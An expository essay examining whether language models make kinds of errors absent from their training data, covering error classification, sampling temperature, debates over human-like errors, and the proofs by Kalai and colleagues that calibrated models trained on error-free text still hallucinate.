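# Whether learned models can make kinds of errors absent from their training data

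## What counts as a new kind of error

Machine learning builds computer programs, called models, from examples instead of hand-written instructions. Models now write prose, solve equations, recognise photographs and draw pictures, and they sometimes make mistakes. People supplied most of the examples, so a model may be repeating their mistakes. Learning from examples may also create mistakes of its own, including some that nobody has ever made. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing something about how a model uses its examples, and defining "kind of error" in a way that does not settle the answer in advance.

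### How a model learns

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes deep learning, the method behind most current AI systems. A deep-learning model is a layered network of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. When the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, without anyone writing rules for the model to follow. In a model for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. If the examples are labelled photographs, training fits a function to them that gives a label to any photograph, including one taken years later.

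For text, training fits a probability distribution. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units that are often pieces of words or numbers. After any run of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(whole text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

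*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains how training shapes the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. For each token in the training text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is small when that probability was high, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training changes the weights to reduce these penalties. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

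This procedure does not limit the model to copying its training text. Hewitt and colleagues note that it can learn that "home" may appear where the training text had "house". A model trained on enough 19th-century romantic poetry can produce new verse in that style. Because a model can produce text it has not seen, it can also make errors that its training text does not contain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that only reproduced a memorised, error-free corpus would make no errors. Such a model would be of little use for answering new questions.

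Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly from the internet, which produces a base model. They then refine it in post-training, either with further examples or with rewards for desirable outputs. The rewards may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. The training data of a finished product therefore includes more than web pages. Because rewards are given for outputs that the model itself produced, a mistake that happens to earn a reward can become common even if no document contained it.

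### New outputs and new kinds

An error can be new in its exact wording without being a new kind of error. If a language model writes "The keys to the cabinet is lost," that exact sentence may well be absent from its training text, but so are many of the model's correct sentences, so this sense of "new" is almost useless. Misspelled words can be new in the same way. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) lists "efforteless" and "oceansic" among the misspellings of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Misspelling is a very old kind of mistake, even if nobody had ever typed "oceansic" before.

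The mistake about the keys is also an old kind of error, though the sentence itself is new. The verb agrees with "cabinet", the nearest noun, instead of "keys". *Broken Agreement* (Bock and Miller, 1991) gives examples of this error from speech, such as "The time for fun and games are over", and one from a newspaper's survey question, "Efforts to make English the official language is gaining strength". Any large collection of web text presumably contains many more.

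Other answers fall between those two. People make the nearest-noun mistake far more often when the subject is singular and the nearby noun plural, as in "the key to the cabinets are", so the sentence about the keys is an example of the rarer case. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested eleven language models on sentences with this structure. Nine of them gave the wrong verb "was" a higher probability after "The slogans on the poster" than after "The slogans on the posters". Von der Malsburg and Padó knew of no study that had found the same effect in human readers, though two had found it in sentence production. If the kind of error is defined as "agreement with the nearest noun", the models do what people do, but if it is defined as "easier processing of a wrong singular verb after a plural subject", they may be doing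 something readers do not.

People who classify errors professionally haven't agreed on how finely to divide them either. *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) describes ERRANT, a program for scoring grammar-correction systems, which can classify the same mistakes at three levels of detail, one with 25 labels and another with 55. *TalkTag* (2026), an annotation scheme for transcribed speech, has separate labels for three main kinds of agreement error, "he go", "he are" and "they is". Under that scheme, "The keys to the cabinet is lost" would get the same label as "they is lost", even though the psychologists' category is defined by the influence of the nearest noun.

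Researchers can, deliberately or not, make a model's error seem new by defining its kind so narrowly that no training example fits, or seem old by widening the definition until one does. Defining the kind before looking at the outputs prevents this. A *kind of error* is then a class of mistakes picked out by a stated rule, such as "the verb agrees with the nearest noun", and the same rule has to apply to the training data, to people and to the model. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) proposes that researchers on language software record their plans in advance, and one of the questions it lists for them to answer before an error analysis is whether they have a fixed scheme of error categories.

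Besides being fixed early, a useful rule for classifying errors predicts where they will occur. For example, "the verb agrees with the nearest noun" predicts errors after "the keys to the cabinet" but not after "the keys to the cabinets". "Ungrammatical sentence" is too broad to make such a specific prediction, and an exact string predicts only itself. Two careful investigators can still choose broader or narrower rules, so calling an error "new" or "old" means little unless the rule is stated.

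### What the data contain and what people do

Whether a kind of error occurs in the training data is a separate question from whether people make it, though discussions of the subject often conflate the two. Combining the answers gives four categories of error.

| | People make this kind of error | People do not make it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind present in the training data | Inherited error: a model writes "could of" for "could have", having learned it from web pages | Machine-made error in the data: a model repeats a nonsense phrase that scanning software created |
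| Kind absent from the training data | Convergent error: a model writes "throwed" although it has met only correct past tenses | Novel error: a model labels a cow on a beach "boat" although every label in its training set was right |

An *inherited error* is of a kind that occurs in the training data and that the model learned from that data. The second condition is needed because the model might have made the same error even if it had been trained on error-free data. A *convergent error* is of a kind that people also make but that is absent from the model's training data, so the model arrived at it independently. A *novel error* is of a kind that is absent from the training data and that people do not make.

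The two "absent" cells depend on showing that something is missing, which is hard to do. Web-scale collections are huge, and developers often keep them secret. It is also hard to show that people don't make an error. Von der Malsburg and Padó caution that researchers have rarely tested readers on plural subjects with a singular distractor, so the effect may seem absent in humans only because too few experiments have looked for it. Verdicts of "convergent" and "novel" are most secure when an investigator built the training data and also tested people on the same items.

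The remaining cell covers errors that are present in the data but were not made by people, which can occur because machines have processed so much text. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s. The digitising process had joined "vegetative" in one column of print to "electron" in another. When they gave language models snippets of the original papers to continue, GPT-3 consistently supplied the phrase, as did later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. From what is known of the models' training sets, they identified Common Crawl, a collection of scraped web pages, as the most likely route. The evidence is indirect, but a model whose training data lacked the phrase would be unlikely to favour it.

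The phrase also appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The same wrong phrase therefore has two origins. A person reading the page is unlikely to join words across a column break, but people do confuse nearly identical words. A stated rule is needed to tell which kind of error is meant.

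Text from language models is a larger and faster-growing source. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages and corrected for errors in the software that detects machine writing. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had generated or edited, up from near zero before 2022. This is a share of pages, not of errors. But if one model makes a new kind of error and its output reaches the web, the next model can learn that error from its training data. Whether an error is "absent from the training data" therefore depends on which model and which data are meant.

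### Possible, frequent and systematic

In a trivial sense, a language model can make almost any error. The last step in computing its probabilities is usually the softmax, a formula that never returns exactly zero, so every string of tokens receives some probability, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) add in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that this is desirable, because a model has to handle the ungrammatical sentences that real users type.

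Training pushes the same way. Since the penalty for a token with almost no probability is enormous, a model does well to hedge by leaving a little probability everywhere. Hewitt and colleagues picture its distribution as a mixture:

P(model) = λ × P(true language) + (1 − λ) × P(nearly even spread over all tokens)

Here λ is a number close to 1. If λ is 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a token that could never occur in real text at that point still has a probability of about four in a million. A particular run of ten such tokens has a probability of around 1 in 10⁵⁴, which is above zero but too small to matter in practice.

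What a system can produce depends on a sampling setting, so it is weak evidence of what its model has learned. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of likeliest tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. After "Donald", a version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so setting the share to 0.95 ruled out every other continuation, including sensible ones.

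To identify a new kind of error, we should ask whether errors of that kind occur at a noticeable rate and whether they are systematic, meaning that they cluster where the rule predicts. Raw probabilities are not enough to determine this. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people write about one moon more often than about several. A fair comparison uses sentences that have the same message and differ in only one way.

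Von der Malsburg and Padó varied the noun just before the verb. On average across their models, the wrong verb in "The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly were" had a probability of about 1 in 6,800. With "posters" in place of "poster", it rose to about 1 in 1,300. That noun should have no influence on the verb, so the fivefold increase means the error is systematic, though it would still be rare in text the models generated freely.

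Error rates can also be high. Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, trained an older type of network only to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, after removing every training example in which subject and verb disagreed. With five test items excluded for unusually high error rates, the networks made no errors when the sentence's two nouns matched in number. In the worst condition with mismatched nouns, they failed 24% to 30% of the time, depending on network size. A forced choice between two answers inflates these rates compared with ordinary writing, but stray probability cannot explain this pattern.

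Whether an error is new affects how people can catch it. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and the counting of surgical instruments all developed around the errors people commonly make. They argue that language models err at seemingly random points and with no drop in confidence, so some of these checks will miss their errors. The essay is about the models of early 2025, and much of its case concerns when errors occur rather than what kind they are. Still, the two questions in the table bear on different repairs. Cleaning the training data can remove an inherited error but not a convergent or novel one, because the data doesn't contain it. A proofreader who knows how people go wrong has a fair chance of spotting "throwed", but has much less reason to question a well-spelled technical term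 that means nothing.

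## Arguments for inherited errors and for new ones

The argument for inherited errors is that developers train a language model to predict text that people wrote, mistakes included, so a better predictor will reproduce the mistakes more faithfully. If writers on some forum type "could of" for "could have" 2% of the time, the average training penalty is lowest when the model gives "of" a 2% probability at that point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that base models may also replicate the many factual errors in large collections of text, though post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions.

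If this simple form of the argument is right, deleting every "could of" from the training text should remove it from the model's writing. A more capable model trained on the original text should write "could of" at the same rate as people do, and should also learn which people write it.

The third step is the most open to doubt, because a model's probabilities are not yet its answers.

### How sampling changes the mistakes

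Most systems that generate text have a setting called temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P_T(x) = P(x)^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of P(y)^(1/T) over every option y)

At temperature T = 1, the program draws from the model's own probabilities. Near zero, it almost always takes the likeliest option. Suppose that chess players in some position find the best move 40% of the time and spread the other 60% evenly over six different blunders. A model that predicts these players perfectly will blunder 60% of the time at T = 1, 27% of the time at T = 0.5, and hardly ever near zero, because no single blunder is as popular as the best move. If the other 60% all goes to the same tempting capture instead, lowering the temperature raises the blunder rate from 60% to 69% at T = 0.5 and to nearly 100% near zero.

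Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model can outplay the people it learned from. They trained small models to predict moves in human chess games from Lichess, and capped the rating of the players each model could learn from. At a temperature near zero, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not beat its sources, which they attributed to less varied data. They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 can never outperform the best of the experts it learned from, because its distribution is the average of theirs. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the averaging-out of experts' errors "skill denoising" and list it as one of three ways in which a model can surpass the people it learned from.

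So a model that predicts text better will not necessarily reproduce more human mistakes. Idiosyncratic slips disappear, while mistakes that most people share can become more common than in the text. This fits the literature on bias, where studies typically find that models exaggerate the biases of their training data and of the people who produced it, according to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026). Low temperature may explain part of that exaggeration.

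### Fallacies learned from correct reasoning

Cleaning the training text might remove "could of" but still leave errors of reasoning. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, argue that a model can pick up people's fallacies from their *correct* reasoning. They start from the erotetic theory of reason, which Koralus helped to develop. On this theory, people treat incoming information as raising a question and then try to answer it as directly as they can.

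Suppose a hand of cards contains at least an ace and a queen, or else at least a king and a jack. When people learn that it contains an ace, most conclude that it also contains a queen. This doesn't follow, because a hand with an ace, a king and a jack but no queen fits both statements. According to the theory, people treat the first statement as a question ("ace and queen, or king and jack?") and take the ace to mean that the answer is "ace and queen".

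The same procedure often gives correct answers. When people are told that there is an ace, and that if there is an ace there is a king, they consider a hand with both cards and a hand without an ace, settle on the first, and correctly conclude that there is a king. The difference shows up only when somebody asks a further question. In the earlier example, asking whether the king-and-jack hand might also hold an ace shows that the queen doesn't follow, whereas no further question would overturn the conclusion that there is a king.

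If one procedure yields both the valid inference and the fallacy, a model that learns the procedure from good examples will also commit the fallacy. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica expect this even when correct judgements vastly outnumber fallacies in the training text, and they expect it to get worse as models approximate ordinary reasoning more closely. If the text contained no fallacies, the model would have converged on these errors rather than inherited them.

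Their own results give this mixed support. GPT-3 produced the predicted fallacy on its own in 18% of 61 problems, and GPT-4 did so in 34%. But when they asked whether the fallacious conclusion followed, the rates were nearly the same, with GPT-3 agreeing on 18% of the problems and GPT-4 on 20%.

I would be wary of the step from "correct examples" to "the shortcut", as would anyone who has marked logic homework.

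Correct text supports the shortcut only if it omits the problems on which the shortcut fails, so a textbook that solves the ace-and-queen puzzle correctly is evidence against it. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica suggest generating large sets of fallacy-prone problems with correct solutions to train models to avoid such errors. Whether error-free data produce the fallacy therefore depends on whether the data include cases where the right and wrong rules give different answers.

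### Copying minds or copying documents

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues more broadly that models trained on the internet should acquire human biases, quirks and limitations. His argument relies on distillation, which trains one neural network to imitate another from its inputs and outputs, without access to its weights. Cannell regards the internet as a partial record of the inputs and outputs of human brains, so that training on it partly distils human minds. He lists some human traits that models appear to have, including a weakness for flattery and trouble multiplying numbers.

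On this view, correct text would presumably carry human habits of thought too, so a model could make human-like errors even after errors were thoroughly removed from its training data, and a more capable model would resemble people more closely. However, a record of outputs may not be enough to identify the process that produced them, because two quite different procedures can give the same outputs throughout the record and different ones elsewhere. Trouble with multiplication is also weak evidence, since people and models could get it wrong for unrelated reasons.

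escarpment's *speaking with ghosts* quotes an October 2025 post in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the same metaphor more cautiously. Karpathy called models a "statistical distillation of humanity's documents", not of its minds, and said they occupy a fundamentally different point in the space of possible intelligences.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examines the source of 32 cognitive biases in models by separating the effects of pretraining on text prediction, later finetuning examples and chance. It finds that the biases come mainly from pretraining and that finetuning then modifies them. But pretraining combines human writing with a particular way of learning from it, and either could have produced the biases.

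### Predicting an error without sharing its cause

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk whom Cannell was answering, denies that a good predictor of people must resemble them. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Anyone can pick two large prime numbers and write their product followed by the primes, but a program that predicts this line from left to right has to factor the product. Predicting someone's mistake is likewise a different task from making it.

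*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, gives the example of an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She doesn't get drunk in the process, and her predictions would be worse if she did.

This argument is about the causes of errors, and it is compatible with models writing "could of". A model that gives "of" a 2% probability after "could" has correctly predicted other people's error, not made a wrong prediction. If the training text had no errors, the model would have no human mistakes to predict, and any errors it still made would come from its own shortcomings and need not look human. More capable models should make fewer of those errors and produce more convincing mistakes when asked to, for example, imitate a careless writer.

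The weak point is the assumption that copying the faulty process is a bad way to predict it. People often predict one another by putting themselves in the other person's place. According to the supplement, this works because people share a brain structure, which a model lacks at the start of training. But a model has limited resources, and the most efficient way to predict a systematic mistake may be to run the process that causes it. The example of the actress gives little support here, because drunkenness would spoil all her predictions, whereas a shortcut that most people take does little harm to a model that predicts people. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, object more generally to inferring what happens inside a model from the simplicity of its training objective.

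In *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023), Max H, a writer on the forum LessWrong, applies Yudkowsky's distinction to the evidence. Max H argues that models and people make similar mistakes mostly because they have similar skill, since the models of the time predicted some texts about as well as a distracted person would. Max H also imagines a model trained only on the output of computer programs. It would probably continue a log file by interpolating between logs it had memorised, without doing anything that resembled running the original program.

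If Max H is right, models resemble people only until they become more skilled, and there is no special reason to expect a model trained on error-free data to go through that stage. But equal skill only explains why two systems fail equally often. It doesn't explain why they give the same wrong answers, since two students who each score 70% can miss entirely different questions. Max H notes that there are many ways to be wrong, which makes a close match in specific wrong answers harder to dismiss.

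### Errors that look strange

If models err for different reasons than people do, some of their errors should look odd to us. Schneier and Sanders describe model errors as scattered and confident. In their example, a model is as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. A person who gets one calculus problem wrong, by contrast, usually gets others wrong too, and often admits to not knowing.

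Schneier and Sanders concede that many model errors resemble human ones. Rewording a question changes a model's answer, just as it changes people's answers to opinion polls. Some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than its middle, as people do. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else, are ones people use on each other, although no person would fall for a dangerous question spelled out in pictures made of keyboard characters. Schneier and Sanders also compare models' tendency to guess familiar place names, such as "America", to the human habit of giving the first answer that comes to mind. Accurate training text could produce that last error if it mentioned America more often than Bhutan.

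Schneier and Sanders describe how models err more than why, so their essay supports only loose predictions. One is that removing human mistakes from the training data should do little to prevent mistakes that no human makes. Another is that the errors that remain as models become more capable need not be more humanlike. Schneier and Sanders suggest, however, that developers could make errors more humanlike in post-training by penalising unintelligible mistakes more heavily.

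The least secure claim in the argument for new kinds of error is that models' errors don't cluster. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday reasoning problems to 142 people and 46 language models. The model that matched people best tended to prefer the right answer more strongly on the types of problem that people answered more accurately, with a correlation of 0.89.

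Correct text can lead a model to make a new kind of error because of what the text omits. Psychologists test children's grasp of false beliefs with stories such as one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Keller and Eisenmann recount that when Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still did not take into account that the person in the story could see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues later found that many such failures disappeared when the story stated what transparency implies. People presumably seldom write down that they can see through a transparent bag, because it is obvious.

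Marin-Llobet and colleagues offer two further candidates for errors absent from the training data. Models prefer text written by models to text written by people, and in selection tasks they develop biases towards invented social groups. The second is the stronger candidate, because nobody could have written about those groups beforehand. But if the error is described as generalising about a group from a few early encounters, people make it too, and the training text is full of examples.

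### Quick guesses, whatever the data

Another explanation for human-like errors came up in the discussion under Cannell's post. A commenter, faul_sname, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, at temperature zero, predict what Python would print in response to a series of commands. The commands set a to 3 and b to 5, printed their sum, and then swapped their values.

| Command | Model's prediction | Correct output |
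|---|---|---|
| a * b | 15 | 15 |
| a / b | 1.0 | 1.6666666666666667 |
| a, then a / b (twice over) | 5, then 1.0 (both times) | 5, then 1.6666666666666667 |
| b | 3 | 3 |
| a / b | 1.6666666666666667 | 1.6666666666666667 |

A machine produced most of the text that looks like this example, and Python's output doesn't contain lapses of attention, so the 1.0 is unlikely to be a correct prediction of somebody's mistake. The error looked to faul_sname like the slip of a person who wasn't paying much attention. In a later comment under Max H's post, faul_sname explained the resemblance by arguing that a model and a person making a snap judgement are doing the same sort of thing, and would make similar errors even after learning from a stream of data that no human had produced.

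Another commenter objected that a more human mistake would have been 0.6, from forgetting the swap and dividing 3 by 5. That is a good objection, but a human mistake could also produce 1.0. Someone who does the swap one step at a time might set a to b's value, 5, and then set b to a's new value, also 5, so that a / b is 1.0. Beginners do write this bug in other programming languages. However, the same mistake would make a * b equal to 25, and the model answered 15. Alternatively, the model may have dropped the remainder, as an older version of Python did when dividing whole numbers, in which case correct transcripts could have misled it. But that version would have printed 1 rather than 1.0.

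No single rule neatly fits the whole session. The repeated 1.0s add little evidence, because once a transcript contains one wrong answer, it is reasonable to predict the same answer again, as a faulty program would probably repeat itself. Max H used a similar session to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. The example shows that a model can make an understandable mistake about machine-written text, but it doesn't show that people would make the same mistake.

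According to faul_sname, models trained on error-free data, including data from machines, should still make human-like errors. More capable models should make better snap judgements but keep the characteristic lapses. faul_sname compared GPT-4's chess to that of a slightly drunk grandmaster playing fast and blindfolded, rather than that of a novice trying hard.

Studdiford and Lupyan make the fullest recent case for this position. They argue that neural networks, including brains, normally solve problems by matching patterns, not just when proper reasoning fails. For instance, both people and models do well when soup is on the stove and someone turns the stove on, but often miss that soup on the table will get colder. When Studdiford and Lupyan disturbed parts of a model, the parts that responded to a problem's specific content mattered more to how closely the model resembled people than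 the parts that responded to the problem's abstract structure.

Their strongest models fit the theory less well. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the problems correctly and GPT-5.2 87%, against 71% for people, and both matched human responses less closely than weaker models did, as Max H's account predicts. A defender of the snap-judgement view could reply that developers trained DeepSeek-R1 to reason in writing before it answers, so it no longer relies on quick guesses. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also reports a partial match, with human-like proportions of error types but weaker order effects.

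Errors may well be unavoidable for any system that generalises. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) compares models' false statements to optical illusions, which arise from the same mechanisms that make sight work. But different mechanisms could produce different errors, so the comparison doesn't show that models should make the same errors as people.

The larger problem for the snap-judgement view is that the models in these comparisons learned from human text, so they may have inherited their errors from it. Von der Malsburg and Padó raise the same doubt about grammar, where models may make human-like agreement errors only because their training text contains such errors. To avoid this difficulty, faul_sname proposed training both a person and a model to predict a partly predictable sequence, then checking whether they make the same types of errors.

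## Proofs about models trained on error-free text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang published in September 2025, contains a proof that assumes every training example is correct and still derives errors in the model's output. Errors in the training data therefore cannot be the only source of a model's mistakes. The proof applies to base models of any architecture and does not depend on the model writing one word at a time.

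Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible strings and divide it into valid strings, V, and errors, E. In their running example each string states somebody's birthday. The sentence with the right date belongs to V, and the same sentence with any of the other 364 dates belongs to E. The training text comes from a distribution p that gives every string in E a probability of zero. The model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

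err = p̂(E)

A model that only repeats its training text never errs, and neither does one that only writes "I don't know", so the proof cannot show that every model errs. It has to connect errors to something good text predictors do that these two models don't.

### From judging text to writing it

The connection is a quiz that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid strings drawn from p, and the other half are errors drawn evenly from E. The task is to tell which is which. Any language model can take the quiz if we read its probabilities as answers: "valid" if it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of items on which this rule goes wrong. Then

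err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

A model that misjudges 10% of the quiz must therefore write errors at least 20% of the time, minus two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. It is only 1/364 for birthdays, but it equals 1 for true-or-false questions, which makes the bound useless. The second, δ, measures calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match real frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all strings it rates above the threshold and the total that p gives to the same strings.

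The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. If the model classifies an error as valid, it has given that string a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there. The other mistake is to classify valid strings as errors. Suppose the misclassified strings have a total probability of 20% under p, and so make up 10% of the quiz. If δ is zero, the model also puts 20% of its probability on strings that each get at most 1/|E|. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are only |V| of them, so errors must account for the rest.

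Two imaginary models illustrate the effect of δ. Both are trained on the same birthdays, which account for 80% of the birthday statements that p produces. The other 20% concern people whom the training text never mentions. The first model only repeats its training text. It fails the quiz on every true statement about the other people, so 2 × err_iiv is 20%. But δ is also 20%, because the model puts all its probability on strings to which p gives only 80%. The lower bound on its error rate is therefore zero or less, and the model generates no errors. The second model reserves 20% of its probability for the unmentioned people and, having no information about their birthdays, spreads it evenly over all 365 dates. Its δ is zero, and its error rate is just under 20%.

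Training for text prediction favours the second model. Suppose a model gives too little total probability to the strings above the threshold. Multiplying each of their probabilities by a number s slightly above 1, and then rescaling all probabilities to add up to one, would lower the average penalty on text from p. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the penalty falls as s rises from 1. As long as δ is not zero, a simple adjustment of this kind would improve the model's predictions, and a flexible model should have learned it by the end of training. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that it was well calibrated before reinforcement learning.

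This argument is about the penalty on new text drawn from p. A model could reach the lowest possible penalty on its own training sample by memorising it. The bound therefore applies to models that predict new text well, which is what developers want from a base model.

### Facts with no pattern

The bound matters only if the quiz is hard. Birthdays make it hard because a person's name reveals nothing about the date. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already proved a version of the result for such arbitrary facts. The 2025 version adds prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". Its proof uses the fact that a model's output cannot depend on birthdays missing from its training text. One can therefore treat those dates as if they were chosen at random after training ended, so no training method can beat chance at guessing them.

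What remains is to estimate how often the missing birthdays come up. For this Kalai and colleagues use an estimator due to Alan Turing. If 20 of the last 100 birds that a birdwatcher recorded belong to species that appear only once in the record, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the *singleton rate*, sr, is the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

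err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a singleton rate of 0.20 and N = 100 million, this gives

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

The second half of the theorem gives an efficient way to build a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 20.1% in this example. The best error rate for a calibrated model therefore lies between about 18% and 20%. The lower bound is weaker for smaller collections, falling below 8% with a million examples and becoming uninformative with 10,000.

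Birthdays that occur once in the training data matter to this result because a large number of them is a sign that many more people do not appear at all. A model may still correctly remember every birthday that occurs once.

One form of the earlier theorem's bound also depends on the size of the collection. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this form becomes vacuous once the collection is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, so it does not rule out ending hallucination with more data. Under an extra regularity assumption, the dependence on size disappears, and a calibrated model's rate of false statements roughly equals the probability of the facts it has not seen.

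In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation by training models only on true statements. Their simplest models learned from 10,000 samples of film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and predicted each entry from the one before it. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' outputs that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

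A model of this type can only join entries that were adjacent in some true record. Each false record therefore combines parts of true ones, such as a real film, director and genre followed by the year of a different film in the same genre. Rare facts do not fully explain these errors, because the models' one-entry memory also contributes to them. Miao and Kearns report that models with longer memories produced fewer false records, though the overall relation stayed the same.

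Miao and Kearns's other experiment concerns δ. If calibration forces a model to err, then making calibration worse should reduce errors. They fine-tuned small language models on synthetic biographies and, for some models, included 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. In T5-Small, this worsened calibration and, as predicted, cut false statements by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two versions of GPT-2, however, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8% to 10%.

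### Invented facts as a kind of error

Some writers use "hallucination" for any false output. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, use it only for plausible falsehoods of unclear origin. They exclude miscalculations and false claims that come from errors in the training data, such as "The Earth is flat". In the setting of Kalai and colleagues, the training data contain no false statements, so an invented fact cannot have a source in the data.

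It is harder to tell whether real models copied their errors from training data, but some errors don't look copied. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, which Carnegie Mellon accepted in 2001. Each chatbot gave a different wrong title. One attributed the dissertation to Carnegie Mellon in 2002, another to Harvard in 2005 and the third to MIT in 2007. These answers vary too much to have all come from a single mistaken web page.

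Whether people make the same kind of error depends on the rule used to classify errors. If the rule is "states a specific answer without any evidence for it", people make this error too. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in written exams. Under that rule, an invented birthday from a model trained on error-free data is a convergent error. But few people would give a stranger's exact birthday after being told to answer only if they knew it, so the same output could be novel under a narrower rule.

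### A grammatical error absent from the data

Birthdays are an extreme case because no rule generates them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model has to observe, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. Grammar is systematic, and correct sentences repeatedly show its rules, so one might expect a model trained only on such sentences to follow them.

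Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample. A trigram model, a type that dominated the field in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. Suppose that its training text consists of equal numbers of two sentences:

- She lost it and was completely out of her mind.
- He lost it and was completely out of his mind.

When the model has to choose between "her" and "his", the two words it can see are "out of" in both cases. It must therefore give "her" the same probability, q, whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". It is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first case and q in the second. If the two openings are equally common, its average error rate is

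½ × (1 − q) + ½ × q = ½

Changing q does not change the error rate, and any probability that the model gives to other words raises it. So every trigram model has an error rate of at least one half on this pair. Training on a thousand more copies of the two sentences would not help, and neither would cleaning the data, because the sentences contain no errors.

The general theorem behind the example covers multiple-choice questions with one right answer and at least C options. It gives err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt, where opt is the lowest quiz error that any model of the given type can achieve. In the example, C is 2 and opt is ½. The bound does not include δ, so it also holds for badly calibrated models.

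This proves that a model can make a grammatical error that its training data do not contain. The error is a possessive in "out of … mind" that does not match the subject. No training sentence contains this error, but half of the model's completions do. The error is systematic, because the width of the model's window explains why it occurs where it does. The proof does not address whether the error is convergent or novel, but it may well be convergent, since learners of English also mix up "his" and "her".

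Current models can look back over many thousands of words and handle this sentence easily. But any type of model will represent some patterns badly, and a model cannot learn a pattern it cannot represent, even from correct data. Kalai and colleagues' modern example is counting the letters in a word, which is awkward for a model that processes text as tokens.

### Other causes of error

Kalai and colleagues trace errors in base models to several causes, including the two above. Of the causes they discuss, only copying from faulty data passes on errors already in the training data. They do not analyse it formally because they consider it self-evident, but they expect it to push real error rates above their bounds.

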